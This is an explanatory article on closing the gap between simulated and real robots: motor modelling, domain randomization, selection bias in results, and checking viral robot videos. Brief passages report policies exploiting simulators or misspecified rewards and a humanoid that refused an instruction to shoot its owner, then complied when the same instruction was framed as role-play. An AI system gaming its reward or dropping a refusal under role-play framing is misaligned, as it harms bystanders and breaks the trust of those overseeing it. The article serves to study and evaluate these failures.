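Engineers can also search for dangerous behaviour. Choromanski and colleagues edited images to add hazards and ran a policy on them in the world model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team reproduced both behaviours on the real robot with props. Such a search shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

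A success rate can also miss bad behaviour. A test that checks only whether the laptop's lid is closed would count this run as a success, and one that checks only whether a robot reaches its goal would pass a robot that drags one leg. Measures of posture, smoothness, energy use and path length catch some of this behaviour. For the rest, people can rate videos without knowing which policy or simulator setting produced them, and record what looked odd before they see the scores.

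Robots wear during testing. If a team tests one policy on Monday and another on Friday, looser gears may make the second look worse. The team can mix the order of the policies and repeat a fixed test motion each day. A rise in the motor current during that motion points to more friction, and a wider gap when a joint reverses points to play in the gears. Both changes may leave the success rate unaffected until the robot starts to fail.

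Published results can also look better than typical ones because teams choose what to publish. Suppose a team trains ten policies that each have a true success rate of 70 percent, tests each one 20 times, and reports the best. On average, that policy will have succeeded 17 times, or 85 percent. A Wilson interval around this figure doesn't correct for choosing the best result. A video of the best of many attempts has the same bias.

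*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) proposes ranking the policies from one training run by their estimated worst-case performance in simulation, instead of cherry-picking among them. It compares this ranking with the rewards the policies earn on hardware. Fixing the selection rule in advance makes it harder to choose a result that was good by luck. The simplest check is to test the chosen policy again in new trials, report only the results of those trials, and state how many policies and attempts preceded them.

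## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Engineers can narrow the performance gap either by making the simulated and real robots more alike or by training a policy that copes with their differences. Making them more alike requires taking measurements, which can damage the robot. Training a policy to cope with the differences requires little or no real data, but the robot may then move more cautiously than its hardware allows. Most successful projects combine the two approaches, so it is often hard to tell how much each one contributed.

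### Measuring the robot

*System identification* means measuring the real robot to set the simulator's parameters. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sim-to-Real* for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot whose eight motors have no gears. They took the robot apart, weighed its parts, located each part's centre of mass, and measured the friction in the motors. Inertia is hard to measure directly, so they estimated it from each part's shape and mass.

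Researchers measured the delay by sending a motor a command that lasted one time step and timing how long the sensors took to report a movement. The delay was about 3 milliseconds for the motor's own controller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that ran the policy. In simulation, they then delayed the policy's sensor readings to match.

The simulated motors needed two corrections. The Bullet physics engine chose each motor's torque to make the joint satisfy a condition at the end of a time step, but a real controller can use only the current angle and speed. With high gains, a simulated joint could therefore stay steady while a real one oscillated. The torque of a real motor also levels off as the current rises. Before Tan and colleagues added this effect to the simulator, controllers that worked in simulation often made the real Minitaur sink down or fail to lift its feet.

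Training in the uncorrected simulator produced a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. Training in the corrected simulator produced a gallop that reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. Trotting policies failed on the robot if the simulator lacked either the motor model or the delay.

### Fitting the simulator to recorded motion

Taking a robot apart isn't always possible, and nobody can weigh the friction inside a gearbox. Engineers can instead adjust the simulator until it reproduces a recorded motion. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, did this for a motor from the ROKI-2 robot, which has a gear ratio of 210 to 1. The procedure has four steps:

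1. Send the real joint a series of target angles under known loads, and record its angle and speed.
2. Cut the recording into short segments, and start the simulated joint from the measured state at the beginning of each one.
3. Send the simulated joint the same targets, and add up the squared differences between its motion and the recording.
4. Change the simulator's parameters to reduce that sum, and repeat from step 3.

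Step 4 can use an evolution strategy, a trial-and-error method that tests many variations of the parameters and builds on the ones that fit best. A *differentiable* simulator instead calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error, so the program can adjust all the parameters at once to reduce it. For three parameters (stiffness, damping and the inertia of the spinning motor parts), both methods reached the same accuracy in about 1.4 minutes. Trial and error becomes impractical for a neural network with about 1,200 weights, which the differentiable simulator fitted in two minutes.

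The table gives the average error in the joint's angle on a recording that the models had not seen.

| Motor model | Error (milliradians) |
|---|---|
| Network trained on torque from a test stand | 14.20 ± 11.50 |
| Three fitted parameters | 8.73 ± 5.31 |
| Network fitted through the simulator | 7.54 ± 4.57 |
| Learned correction to the commands | 7.17 ± 4.56 |

The reduction from 14.20 to 7.54 milliradians, or from 0.8 to 0.4 degrees, is partly due to a weak baseline. The test stand had recorded mostly steady motion, but a robot's joints constantly speed up and slow down. Three parameters were enough to produce about four-fifths of the improvement.

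These figures measure how well the models reproduce one motor's motion, not how well a robot walks. To test walking, Kovalev and colleagues fitted the motor friction, damping and inertia of another robot, the miniPi, and trained one policy with the fitted values and one with the simulator's default values. In ten runs of seven seconds each, the policy trained with default values travelled an average of 1.12 metres and turned 109 degrees off course, while the one trained with fitted values averaged 1.64 metres and 27 degrees. Fitting the values clearly helped, but the robot still couldn't walk straight. The test did not include a policy trained with randomized parameters.

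### Learning how the motors behave

Some motors are too complicated to model with a few parameters. ANYmal's joints contain springs, and an earlier model of them needed nearly a hundred parameters. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) instead used an *actuator network*, a small neural network that predicts a joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the target angle, measured now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds. The earlier measurements help because the sensors do not capture everything that happens inside the actuator.

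Collecting the data took less than four minutes. The robot moved its feet in waves at 1 to 25 cycles per second while people pushed it, and sensors recorded the torque in all twelve joints 400 times a second. A network trained on a narrower range of frequencies made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally. On recordings held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that produces any torque instantly. The errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 on motions produced by the finished walking policies.

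The real ANYmal could not take a single step without falling when its policy was trained in a simulator with ideal motors, or in one with a formula-based motor model that the team had tuned for more than a week. In both cases its legs shook violently. With the actuator network and the same training procedure, the robot followed joystick commands, and a separately trained policy ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating ANYmal's previous record of 1.2.

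#### Without torque sensors

Many robots can't supply this kind of data because their joints have no torque sensors. Motor current is a poor substitute in an arm with harmonic drives, which are compact gears with complicated friction. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) used such an arm, a Unitree Z1 Pro, on the back of a 60-kilogram four-legged robot, the Unitree B2.

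Their *unsupervised actuator net*, or UAN, learns a correction to the simulated torque. The team recorded about 50 seconds of motion for each joint and about five minutes with all joints moving at random. They started the simulated arm from a recorded state and applied the recorded torques plus the network's corrections. They did not know the correct torques, so they trained the network by reinforcement learning and rewarded it when the simulated joints moved like the real ones.

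Every joint in the arm uses the same network, which takes as input the last 0.1 seconds of that joint's position and speed errors. This design keeps the network from memorizing motions of the whole arm. It matched the recordings, including one of a throw that wasn't in its training data, better than five alternatives did. Policies trained with this model threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres on the real robot, slightly further than in simulation.

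#### ASAP

The fourth motor model in the ROKI-2 table imitates a method called ASAP, which corrects the policy's commands instead of the torque. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, developed it for a Unitree G1 humanoid that copies athletic movements:

1. Train a policy in simulation to follow human movements taken from video.
2. Run the policy on the real robot. Record its commands and the resulting motion, using a motion-capture system as well as the robot's own sensors.
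3. Start the simulated robot from a recorded state, and send it the recorded command plus a correction from a second network. Train that network to make the simulated robot move as the real one did, with a penalty for large corrections.
4. Keep the correction network fixed, and train the original policy further in the corrected simulator with its original reward.
5. Run the new policy on the robot without the correction network.

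The corrected simulator in step 4 computes

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's state, $a_t$ the policy's command and $\pi^{\Delta}$ the correction. If the simulated motors are too strong, the network learns to weaken the commands, and the policy has to learn to manage with less strength. The real robot doesn't need the correction because its motors already are that weak.

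Gao and colleagues tried two ways of subtracting the correction from the old policy's commands, which would avoid the extra training. Both methods followed the reference motion worse than the unchanged policy did. The researchers attribute this to looking only one step ahead and to encountering states outside the training data.

Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, but the fast movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during collection. The team therefore used 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints. They tested the correction on a kick and on a one-legged basketball celebration that was not in the recordings. The average position error of the robot's body fell from 61 to 50 millimetres for the kick and from 159 to 112 for the celebration. When they measured positions relative to the trunk, the errors fell by only 8 and 14 percent.

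On hardware, Gao and colleagues compared ASAP only with the same policy before the additional training. They compared it with other methods in simulation, training in Isaac Gym and treating Isaac Sim or Genesis as the real world. For the hardest motions in Genesis, the position error was 129 millimetres with ASAP, 175 without further training, and 186 after ordinary system identification. For easy motions, ASAP and system identification were almost equal, at 125 and 127. Their system identification adjusted only the trunk's mass, its centre of mass and the joint gains, so a version that also fitted motor friction and delay might have done better.

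### Making the real motor match the simulated one

Engineers can also leave the simulator simple and change the controller in the real motor. Yamamori and colleagues, whose formula for the gap between a simulated and a real joint appeared earlier, call this *actuator reality shaping*. From the policy's target angle, the motor's controller works out how the simulated joint would move:

$$F(s) = \frac{K_p}{I_{\text{sim}}s^2 + D s + K_p}$$

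Here $K_p$, $D$ and $I_{\text{sim}}$ are the simulated stiffness, damping and inertia. A simple model of the real motor gives the torque needed to follow that motion, and feedback corrects any deviation. A *disturbance observer* compares the torque with the resulting motion, treats the difference as friction or load, and cancels it. The controller repeats these steps 500 times a second.

The joint's actual angle $y$ is then

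$$y = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta P}{1 + PK}\right)F\,r \;+\; \frac{P}{1 + PK}\,d$$

where $r$ is the target, $d$ a disturbing torque, $P$ the motor's response to torque, $K$ the strength of the feedback and $\Delta P$ the relative error in the motor model. If the model is 20 percent wrong and $PK$ is 9, the motion is off by 0.2 / 10, or 2 percent. For very fast motions $PK$ becomes small, and a motor at its torque limit can't respond at all, so the match holds only within those limits.

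The team tested this on an arm with seven geared joints. A policy trained in simulation traced a figure of eight. The table shows how far the real hand deviated from the simulated one, averaged over five runs.

| Joint controller | Deviation of the hand (mm) |
|---|---|
| Factory controller | 37 |
| Hand-tuned stiffness and damping | 4.7 |
| Reality shaping without the disturbance observer | 2.6 |
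| Reality shaping with it | 1.3 |

The method needs no recordings of the task. The team estimated only each motor's torque constant, inertia and damping, by letting the joint swing like a pendulum. If the motor changes, engineers can adjust its controller and keep the policy. But they need control over the motor's current, which some manufacturers don't allow. The method also treats each joint's inertia as constant, which works with high gear ratios but poorly with low ones, where the posture of the whole limb affects the inertia.

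The equations also imply a problem with loaded joints. Under a steady load of 3 newton-metres, a simulated joint with a stiffness of 30 moves by 0.1 radian, while the real joint hardly moves because its controller cancels the load. This matters more for a leg, which has to support the robot, than for an arm moving through the air, which carries little load. Yamamori and colleagues did get a humanoid to walk this way, but their demonstration included no comparison. They had also randomized the joint gains, the floor's friction and the centre of mass during training, which may have helped the policy tolerate the difference.

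ASAP performed poorly in a test on their arm. The learned corrections grew larger than the policy's own commands and disrupted training, and the result was not much better than the factory controller. However, this version learned from predictions only a sixtieth of a second ahead. Gao and colleagues got their best policies when the correction network trained on one-second stretches, so ASAP may be capable of more than this test showed.

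### Training a policy to tolerate errors

Domain randomization trains one policy in many slightly different simulators instead of searching for a single correct one. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and delay, and the policy has to collect reward with all of them.

It is difficult to choose the range of conditions to simulate. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a robot can brake at up to 5.9 metres per second squared without slipping (the coefficient times gravity). If the policy can't sense the grip in advance, and the penalty for falling is so large that it learns to brake safely on every simulated floor, it will brake only as hard as the most slippery of those floors allows.

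| Friction in training | Braking distance learned | On the real floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.29 m | Slips |
| 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.41 m | Stops safely |
| 0.1 to 1.25 | 2.04 m | Stops safely, but far too late |

The narrow range doesn't include the real floor's friction, so the policy brakes too hard. The widest range includes friction close to that of ice, so the robot brakes on every floor as if it were on ice. If it knew the floor's friction exactly, it could stop in 0.34 metres.

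Tan and colleagues chose their randomization ranges for the Minitaur according to how well they knew each quantity. They varied the mass by only 20 percent either way because they had weighed the parts, but they varied the estimated inertia by 50 percent. The delay ranged from 0 to 40 milliseconds, and friction from 0.5 to 1.25, typical values for rubber feet on carpet. They randomized ten quantities. If each range independently had a 90 percent chance of including the true value, all ten would do so only 35 percent of the time. Good measurements help with randomization too, since they show where to centre the ranges.

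In simulated tests, the randomized policies had a lower average reward than the others, but their reward varied less across conditions. For example, a policy trained without randomization did better when the body's inertia was close to its training value, but its reward could drop sharply when the inertia changed.

The team also made policies more tolerant in a simpler way, by giving them fewer sensor readings. Policies that received the eight motor angles as well as the four readings of the trunk's tilt and rotation earned more reward in simulation, but less on the robot, than policies that received only the four. Having fewer readings gave a policy less opportunity to depend on details of the simulator.

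#### Adapting to recent experience

The robot in the braking example would not have to compromise if it could estimate the grip from its last few steps. *Rapid Motor Adaptation*, by Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik (2021), made this idea popular for legged robots. In simulation, a policy is first trained with information about the robot's body and surroundings that no sensor measures directly, such as friction or extra weight. A second network then learns to infer that information from the robot's recent movements and commands. On the real robot, the second network supplies this estimate to the policy as it runs.

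The policy doesn't change after training, so the robot can adapt only in ways it learned in simulation. If a motor has a kind of friction that the simulator doesn't include, the second network hasn't learned to recognize it and may treat the effect as something it was trained on, such as a heavier load.

#### Random torques in place of random parameters

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, try to cover mismatches that the simulator's own parameters can't express. They start by showing that changing those parameters is equivalent to adding torque at the joints:

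$$\tau_0(s,\ddot q) \;=\; \tau_{\text{input}} + \tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\,p)$$

The left side is the torque needed in the unchanged simulator to accelerate the joints by $\ddot q$ in state $s$, given inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and contact. On the right, $\tau_{\text{input}}$ is the commanded torque, and $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ includes everything that a new set of parameters $p$ would change. Suppose a leg segment weighs 2.2 kilograms instead of 2, with its centre of mass 0.3 metres from the joint. When the robot holds it out horizontally, the extra weight has the same effect as reducing the motor's torque by 0.6 newton-metres.

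Randomization can produce only those torques that some setting of the parameters would cause. No choice of mass or friction reproduces *cogging*, for example, a torque that rises and falls as the motor turns past its magnets. Cha and colleagues therefore generate the extra torque with a small neural network:

$$\tau_\phi = \sigma_{\lim}\,\tanh\big(\mathrm{MLP}_\phi(\hat s)\big)$$

Here $\hat s$ is the rescaled state of the simulated robot, and $\sigma_{\lim}$ limits the size of the torque. The network's weights $\phi$ are drawn at random for each episode and never trained, so the disturbance depends on the robot's motion in a different, unpredictable way each time.

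The method requires no data from the robot. The team used it for walking policies on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid. They report that these policies were more robust than those from existing methods, both in simulation and on the real robot. They also report that the method worked for policies that output joint angles and for those that output torques.

Designers who use random torque still have to choose its range by setting the limit $\sigma_{\lim}$. The range may not cover the real mismatch if the limit is too low, and the policy may become cautious if it is too high. The random torque also depends only on the current moment, so it can't imitate a delay. Cha and colleagues simulate delay separately by holding back the policy's commands.

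### Can tolerance replace an accurate model?

Tan and colleagues trained trotting policies for the Minitaur in the original simulator, in the original simulator with random pushes, and in the corrected simulator with the same pushes. For each version they trained 100 policies, picked the three with the highest simulated reward, and ran each three times on the robot. All the chosen policies did well in simulation. On the robot, only those from the corrected simulator performed about as well as they had in training, so random pushes did not make up for the original simulator's wrong motor model and missing delay.

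The corrected simulator worked better with randomization than without it. The best combination used randomization and only four sensor readings, and all nine of its runs covered more than three metres without a fall. Nine runs of three policies is a small sample, though larger than in most demonstrations.

Fey and colleagues ran a similar test with the Z1 arm bolted in place. They trained throwing policies in six versions of the simulator and ran them on the real arm. The policy from the unmodified simulator failed to throw the ball. Policies trained with randomization were unstable, with or without a network that adapts to recent motion. Policies trained in a simulator with fitted friction, damping and motor inertia, or in one with an actuator network based on motor current, threw well in simulation but transferred less well to the real arm. The policy trained with UAN produced the longest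 real throws and the smallest difference from simulation.

In each of these experiments, the motor model that performed better was the team's own, and the team may have put less work into the randomized alternative. The Franka arm described earlier still supports the same conclusion, because varying its simulator's parameters by up to 10 percent did not help. In addition, the standard simulator modelled the motors of the Minitaur and the Z1 badly. When the simulator is already close to the robot, randomization has smaller errors to cover and can succeed without a special motor model.

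The next table shows what five teams still randomized after they had improved their motors or motor models.

| Robot | Improvement | What training still varied |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur (Tan and colleagues) | Measured motors, delay and masses | Ten quantities, including delay and motor strength, plus pushes |
| ANYmal (Hwangbo and colleagues) | Actuator network | Masses, centres of mass and joint positions |
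| B2 with Z1 arm (Fey and colleagues) | UAN for the arm | Ground, masses, leg motors, delay and pushes, but not the arm's joints |
| miniPi (Kovalev and colleagues) | Fitted motor parameters | Nothing |
| Humanoid (Yamamori and colleagues) | Reality shaping | Joint gains, friction and centre of mass |

The B2 is the clearest case of an accurate model replacing randomization, because the team stopped randomizing exactly the joints for which it had a learned model. For ANYmal, the actuator network modelled the motors, but the model of the body could still be off by up to about 20 percent because it left out cables and electronics. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore trained with 30 variants of the robot. Their policies kept working for more than three months, even after the team added about 2 kilograms of equipment and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff, changes that training on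 an exact model of the original robot would not have protected against.

A more accurate simulator doesn't always produce a better policy, as results with the Franka arm showed. A new simulator therefore has to be judged by the policies trained in it, and the simulators in both the Minitaur and Z1 experiments passed that test.

### Further training on the robot

Training on the robot itself avoids the reality gap because the policy learns from the real motors and floor. The policy can also learn from effects nobody thought to measure. None of the seven projects in this section trained this way. ASAP comes closest, but it uses the robot only to collect data and does the additional training in the simulator.

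Fine-tuning on the real robot probably helps most with tasks in which a failed attempt does little harm. Tan and colleagues point out that other teams had fine-tuned grasping policies on real arms, but that it is hard to collect data continuously and safely with a walking robot. Even a policy that already works can cause damage, as the two broken G1 robots show. Hwangbo and colleagues note that a policy can suddenly behave chaotically partway through training.

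Further training also requires measuring the reward on the physical robot, which often means working in a laboratory with motion capture. The resulting policy is tuned to the robot as it was during training. If the gears wear or someone replaces a motor, it may do worse than a policy trained to cope with variation.

Correcting the simulator with recordings of the robot is a compromise, because it can take little data but corrects only what the recordings contain. Four minutes of data from ANYmal supported hundreds of millions of simulated steps, and several policies could share the same actuator network. However, an ankle correction learned from 100 recordings of a G1 does not correct errors in how the simulator models its shoulders.

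### What better transfer cannot repair

A more accurate motor model doesn't make simulated contact more accurate. Fey and colleagues suspect that the real robot threw slightly further than the simulated one because of errors in simulating the contact between the ball and its bucket. Their robot pulled a cart for 10 metres against 113 newtons of friction, but moved a heavier one, which needed 230 newtons, only about half a metre. In simulation, it had pulled loads of up to 150 kilograms. These methods also don't teach a policy to behave sensibly in situations that training left out, which takes practice with falls and unusual contacts. Jitter may need smoothing methods as well.

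The simulation used for the throwing experiments also omitted the Z1 arm's structural limits, and the task rewarded distance. During development, the fast movements put too much stress on the real arm, causing two links to fail and a third to bend. The team reinforced the arm with an aluminium tube and extra bearings. They suggest including structural limits in future training, which would require either a simulator that predicts the stress or a reward that discourages it.

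Fey and colleagues describe their motor model as a protection against "reward hacking", by which they mean simulator exploitation. An accurate simulator reduces such exploitation but can't correct a misspecified reward. In the earlier T1 example, standing still earned slightly more than walking slowly even with perfect physics, and none of the remedies reverses that order. Randomization could widen the difference, since slippery floors make walking harder but barely affect a robot that stands still. When unwanted behaviour involves movement, better transfer also makes that behaviour more likely to work on the hardware.

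Gao and colleagues had a related problem when training the simulated G1 to jump. The policy failed often at first and learned to stay on the ground, which avoided the penalties for bad landings. They solved this by changing the rule for ending an episode, leaving the physics unchanged. Early in training, an episode ended when the robot strayed more than 1.5 metres from the reference motion, and this limit was gradually reduced to 0.3 metres. The policy therefore had time to learn to balance before it had to jump accurately.

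Even with an accurate motor model, people still had to design the reward for ANYmal. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about two days to tune the reward and starting positions for walking, and about a week for getting up after a fall. Making the robot stand up was easy, but they had to revise the reward several times to make it do so without hard impacts, wildly swinging legs or blows to fragile parts.

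## What can footage of a robot establish?

Hwangbo and colleagues could trace the shaking of ANYmal's legs to a poor motor model because they had torque recordings and a simulator in which to try a better one. Most people who see a robot thrash, kick or collapse have only a short clip, often reposted without a date or place. They can still learn a good deal from it if they first ask whether the events happened, whether somebody staged them, what controlled the robot, what was touching it, and what the clip leaves out. Looking for a fault in the robot's balance policy makes sense only if the clip shows a real robot and not an animation.

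### Did it happen at all?

A video that spread on Instagram in May 2023 shows a warehouse robot smashing a conveyor belt and throwing a box at a worker, with captions about the robot getting angry. In *Are we seeing a machine uprising?*, written for the US fact-checking site PolitiFact, O'Rourke (2023) used an account name visible in the video to find the original, which a film-maker had posted in January 2022. His company makes short science-fiction and horror films, and it had told a commenter that it made this one in Blender, an animation program.

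AI-generated videos need to be checked closely for visual errors. In February 2026, a 48-second clip appeared to show a dozen humanoids firing machine guns on a Chinese shooting range, and one post of it drew more than 1.5 million views. In *Fact check*, Steinwehr (2026) used a reverse image search to find a sharper copy and examined it frame by frame for the broadcaster DW. A magazine vanishes from a rifle two seconds after the robot loads it, a man's hand merges with his radio, and one robot passes straight through a stack of sandbags. The lettering on the robots' chests also appears and disappears, and only partly resembles the maker's name on a real Unitree G1.

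On Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, the clip had a label saying it was AI-generated, but the posts that spread elsewhere did not. Someone had also added the logo of a Chinese state television channel to a similar video, so a broadcaster's logo is weak evidence that a clip is real.

Finding the original is better evidence than finding visual errors, because a generator that makes fewer errors would pass a frame-by-frame check. Viewers can also mistake real footage for fake. When people doubted a video of Walker S2 humanoids, the robots' maker, UBTech, said in a statement carried by Shenzhen Government Online that the video was "100 percent real footage shot on-site". An uncut file, a second camera angle or an outside witness would be more convincing than the company's word.

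### Did somebody stage it?

Footage of a real robot can show a fictional scene. In July 2026, millions of people watched security-camera footage of a humanoid named Joko kicking chairs and hitting people in an Indonesian office. *В Индонезии робот приемом кунг-фу ударил инструктора* (Саможнев, 2026), in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, presented it as another case of humanoids getting out of control. *İnsansı robot insanlıktan çıktı! Ofis çalışanlarına saldırdı*, in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, attributed the behaviour to AI-supported reflexes without naming anyone who had established this.

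There were early signs that the video was staged. Al Jazeera's explainer *لكمات داخل مكتب.. ماذا نعرف عن فيديو الروبوت "جوكو" الذي حيّر الملايين؟* pointed out that the people being hit were laughing and that someone seemed to be directing the robot in other shots. The recording was dated 26 June, more than a week before the clip spread widely, and an account in the robot's name was promising to reveal more the following Monday. None of this proves the video was staged, since people sometimes laugh when they are frightened, and a publicity team can exploit a real accident.

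The Indian Express' *‘Robot uprising’ video goes viral* had found no official confirmation of what had happened or even which robot it was when it was published, but it advised readers not to take the video seriously. Better evidence came later, when the Greek news site Newsbeast reported that the team operating the robot had programmed the moves in advance and posted the video itself. Al Jazeera's *شاهد.. روبوت بشري يهاجم زملاءه في مكتب بإندونيسيا يثير الجدل عالميا* also described a planned demonstration and cited the technology site Interesting Engineering, but it left open whether the robot was playing stored movements or a person was steering it.

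The team's account makes staging the most likely explanation, although Newsbeast doesn't quote anyone from the team. Staging doesn't mean that every blow went to plan, and Türkiye Gazetesi reported that the robot accidentally knocked people to the floor. A fall looks the same on camera whether or not it was scripted.

### Who or what chose the movement?

A robot's movement can come from a script, a remote operator or a policy, and often comes from all three together. In a martial-arts routine, a script may fix the shape of a kick, an operator may press the button that starts it, and a policy may adjust the joints to keep the robot upright. Whether the robot acted "autonomously" then depends on whether the question is about the choice of kick, its timing or the small corrections during it.

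On 1 June 2026, a G1 in a blue clown wig spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in the botanical garden in Urumqi, in north-western China. *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, stresses that the boy had done nothing. According to Newsbeast, the robot was performing a programmed spinning kick when he entered its working area. But the boy's parent, quoted in 林's *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任* for the Hong Kong site HK01, said the park's manager was controlling the robot. *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), from Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), includes the same detail.

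Both accounts can be true, because a manager can start a stored routine with a remote control. A stored kick goes to the same place relative to the robot whether or not a child is there, unless a separate program checks for people. If the routine was programmed, the robot could have kicked the boy without selecting him as a target. The footage alone can't confirm this, and no outlet cites a record of the commands. Enikos' *Βίντεο*, another Greek report, describes the cause as unknown.

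A policy may have produced the movement in another accident, in February 2026, when a G1 fell in front of an audience and struck a man in the face. Eren Chen wrote on the social network X that the robot had kicked him while trying to get up, because its training rewarded standing up by any means. That is plausible, since ANYmal's reward for getting up also needed changes to prevent wild leg swings. But Chen cites no record from the robot, and ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports that the limbs hit the man during the fall. Here the video could help to show which account is right. If the foot reaches his face before the robot's body reaches the floor, the get-up policy can't have caused the blow unless it started early.

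#### People behind the robot

Teleoperation is easy to hide because the operator only has to stay out of frame. Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They’re Legit After Elon Musk Fudged Demo* describes a video of Tesla's Optimus humanoid in which someone just off-screen controlled the robot. Other companies then began labelling their own videos "no teleoperation". Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports that people helped operate the Optimus robots that mingled with guests and served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024.

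At a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized", an Optimus handing out water bottles raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that incidents like this have led some people to question how autonomous the robot is. The gesture would fit a robot copying a hidden operator who was taking off a headset, but a robot may also throw up its arms as it loses its balance. A record of the control mode would show whether an operator was controlling the robot at the time.

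The same uncertainty affects a video from December 2025 in which a G1 kicks an engineer. *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the "incorrect kicking action" as harm caused by an AI system. It also describes the G1 as able to imitate motion in real time. If the robot was copying a person, it may have reproduced that person's kick accurately, in which case the only mistake was the engineer standing within reach.

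### Was something holding, pushing or tripping the robot?

The cause of a fall may be at the edge of the picture or hidden by the robot's body. Mint, an Indian newspaper, describes a humanoid dancing to "Billie Jean" on a stage in a robot shop in Shenzhen. It stumbles over a step, regains its balance, keeps dancing, and crashes at the same spot. Two stumbles in one place are stronger evidence that the step was the cause than a single fall would be. A robot that doesn't use cameras to walk can't detect a step before touching it, and a stored dance can bring it back to the same place every time.

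At a school sports day in Xinjiang, a robot performing martial arts fell as children ran onto the field. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that it tripped after "getting confused by the presence of too many people" and then threw kicks at the performers. The video can show the children arriving and the robot falling, but not whether the robot was confused. A stored routine that kept running after the fall would also produce kicks from the ground, in whatever direction the robot faced. Engineers could test this explanation by checking whether the robot's joint movements after the fall match the next moves in the routine, in the same order.

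A safety rope deserves as much attention as a step, because it can hold up part of the robot's weight, pull its trunk to one side or lift its feet off the floor. Dong and colleagues' experiments with a suspended G1 show how much this can matter. A viewer watching only the flailing arms may not notice whether the rope is slack or tight.

### What came before and after the cut?

A 2023 clip showed Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot, moving boxes and then suddenly collapsing. Posts claimed it had worked for 15 minutes and then chosen to shut itself down. Swann (2023) obtained the context from Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, for *Do robots get tired of working, too?*, another PolitiFact article. Digit had given about 20 hours of demonstrations at a four-day trade show, with a 99 percent success rate and a couple of falls. The company's spokeswoman thought a software bug or a minor sensor error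 had probably caused the fall in the clip.

A 15-second clip covers about 0.02 percent of 20 hours. Two falls in those 20 hours would mean one every ten hours on average, but people who saw only the clip of a fall couldn't tell how often the robot fell. The figures come from the company, which has an interest in them, but they describe the whole period from which somebody selected the clip. Footage of successful demonstrations has the same problem. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns that a robot's performance in a video doesn't show that it can repeat the task reliably. Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded Agility Robotics, adds that viewers wrongly expect a dancing robot to be able to do everything a dancing person can.

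Important events before a clip may also involve no movement. A G1 fell at the start of a half-marathon in Beijing in 2025. TechSpot reports that, according to Unitree, the person assisting the robot had run it without the company's algorithms. Newsbeast describes an experiment in which a humanoid called Max refused a direct instruction to shoot its owner with a BB gun, then did so when the owner presented the same instruction as part of a role-play. A clip of only the shot would leave out the refusal and the role-play.

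Accounts can differ even about the seconds after an event. 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, says the Urumqi robot stopped performing immediately after the kick and backed away. Enikos reports that it lost its balance, took a few steps back and carried on. The first version can look like alarm or regret, while the second suggests that the routine continued regardless. Both outlets describe a widely shared video, so a longer copy might show which account is right.

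### The Unitree H1 in the factory

The best-known clip of a humanoid robot apparently attacking people spread in early May 2025. It shows two men standing beside a robot that hangs from, or is tied to, a small crane. The robot begins to flail, equipment falls over, the men back away, and one of them takes hold of the crane or its harness. Knutsson, in *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, traces the first post to Reddit.

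Reports differ on details that should be visible in the footage. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) describes flailing arms and legs, while TechSpot describes the robot flailing its arms as it walks forward. Boing Boing (2025) reports that a worker pulled the crane back and that the robot stopped once it hung in the air. heise online's *Malfunction* adds that the robot's movements had shifted its suspension, that an engineer switched the robot off, and that nobody was injured.

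The place and date are uncertain too. Most outlets put the clip in a Chinese factory, but the YouTube channel Chris Wabs placed it at a public event where Unitree was about to demonstrate the robot. TechSpot calls the video undated and says only that the machine resembles an H1, whereas Ngo treats the model as confirmed. Robotics & Automation News (2025) acknowledged that details were scarce but said software faults had caused many similar incidents.

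New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* has the fullest discussion of possible causes, reporting the YouTube channel's theory and adding another. No log or test accompanies any of the explanations in the table.

| Explanation | Who proposed it | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| A rope at the head disturbed the robot's balance, and it made violent corrections | Chris Wabs, as reported by New Atlas | The rope is visible |
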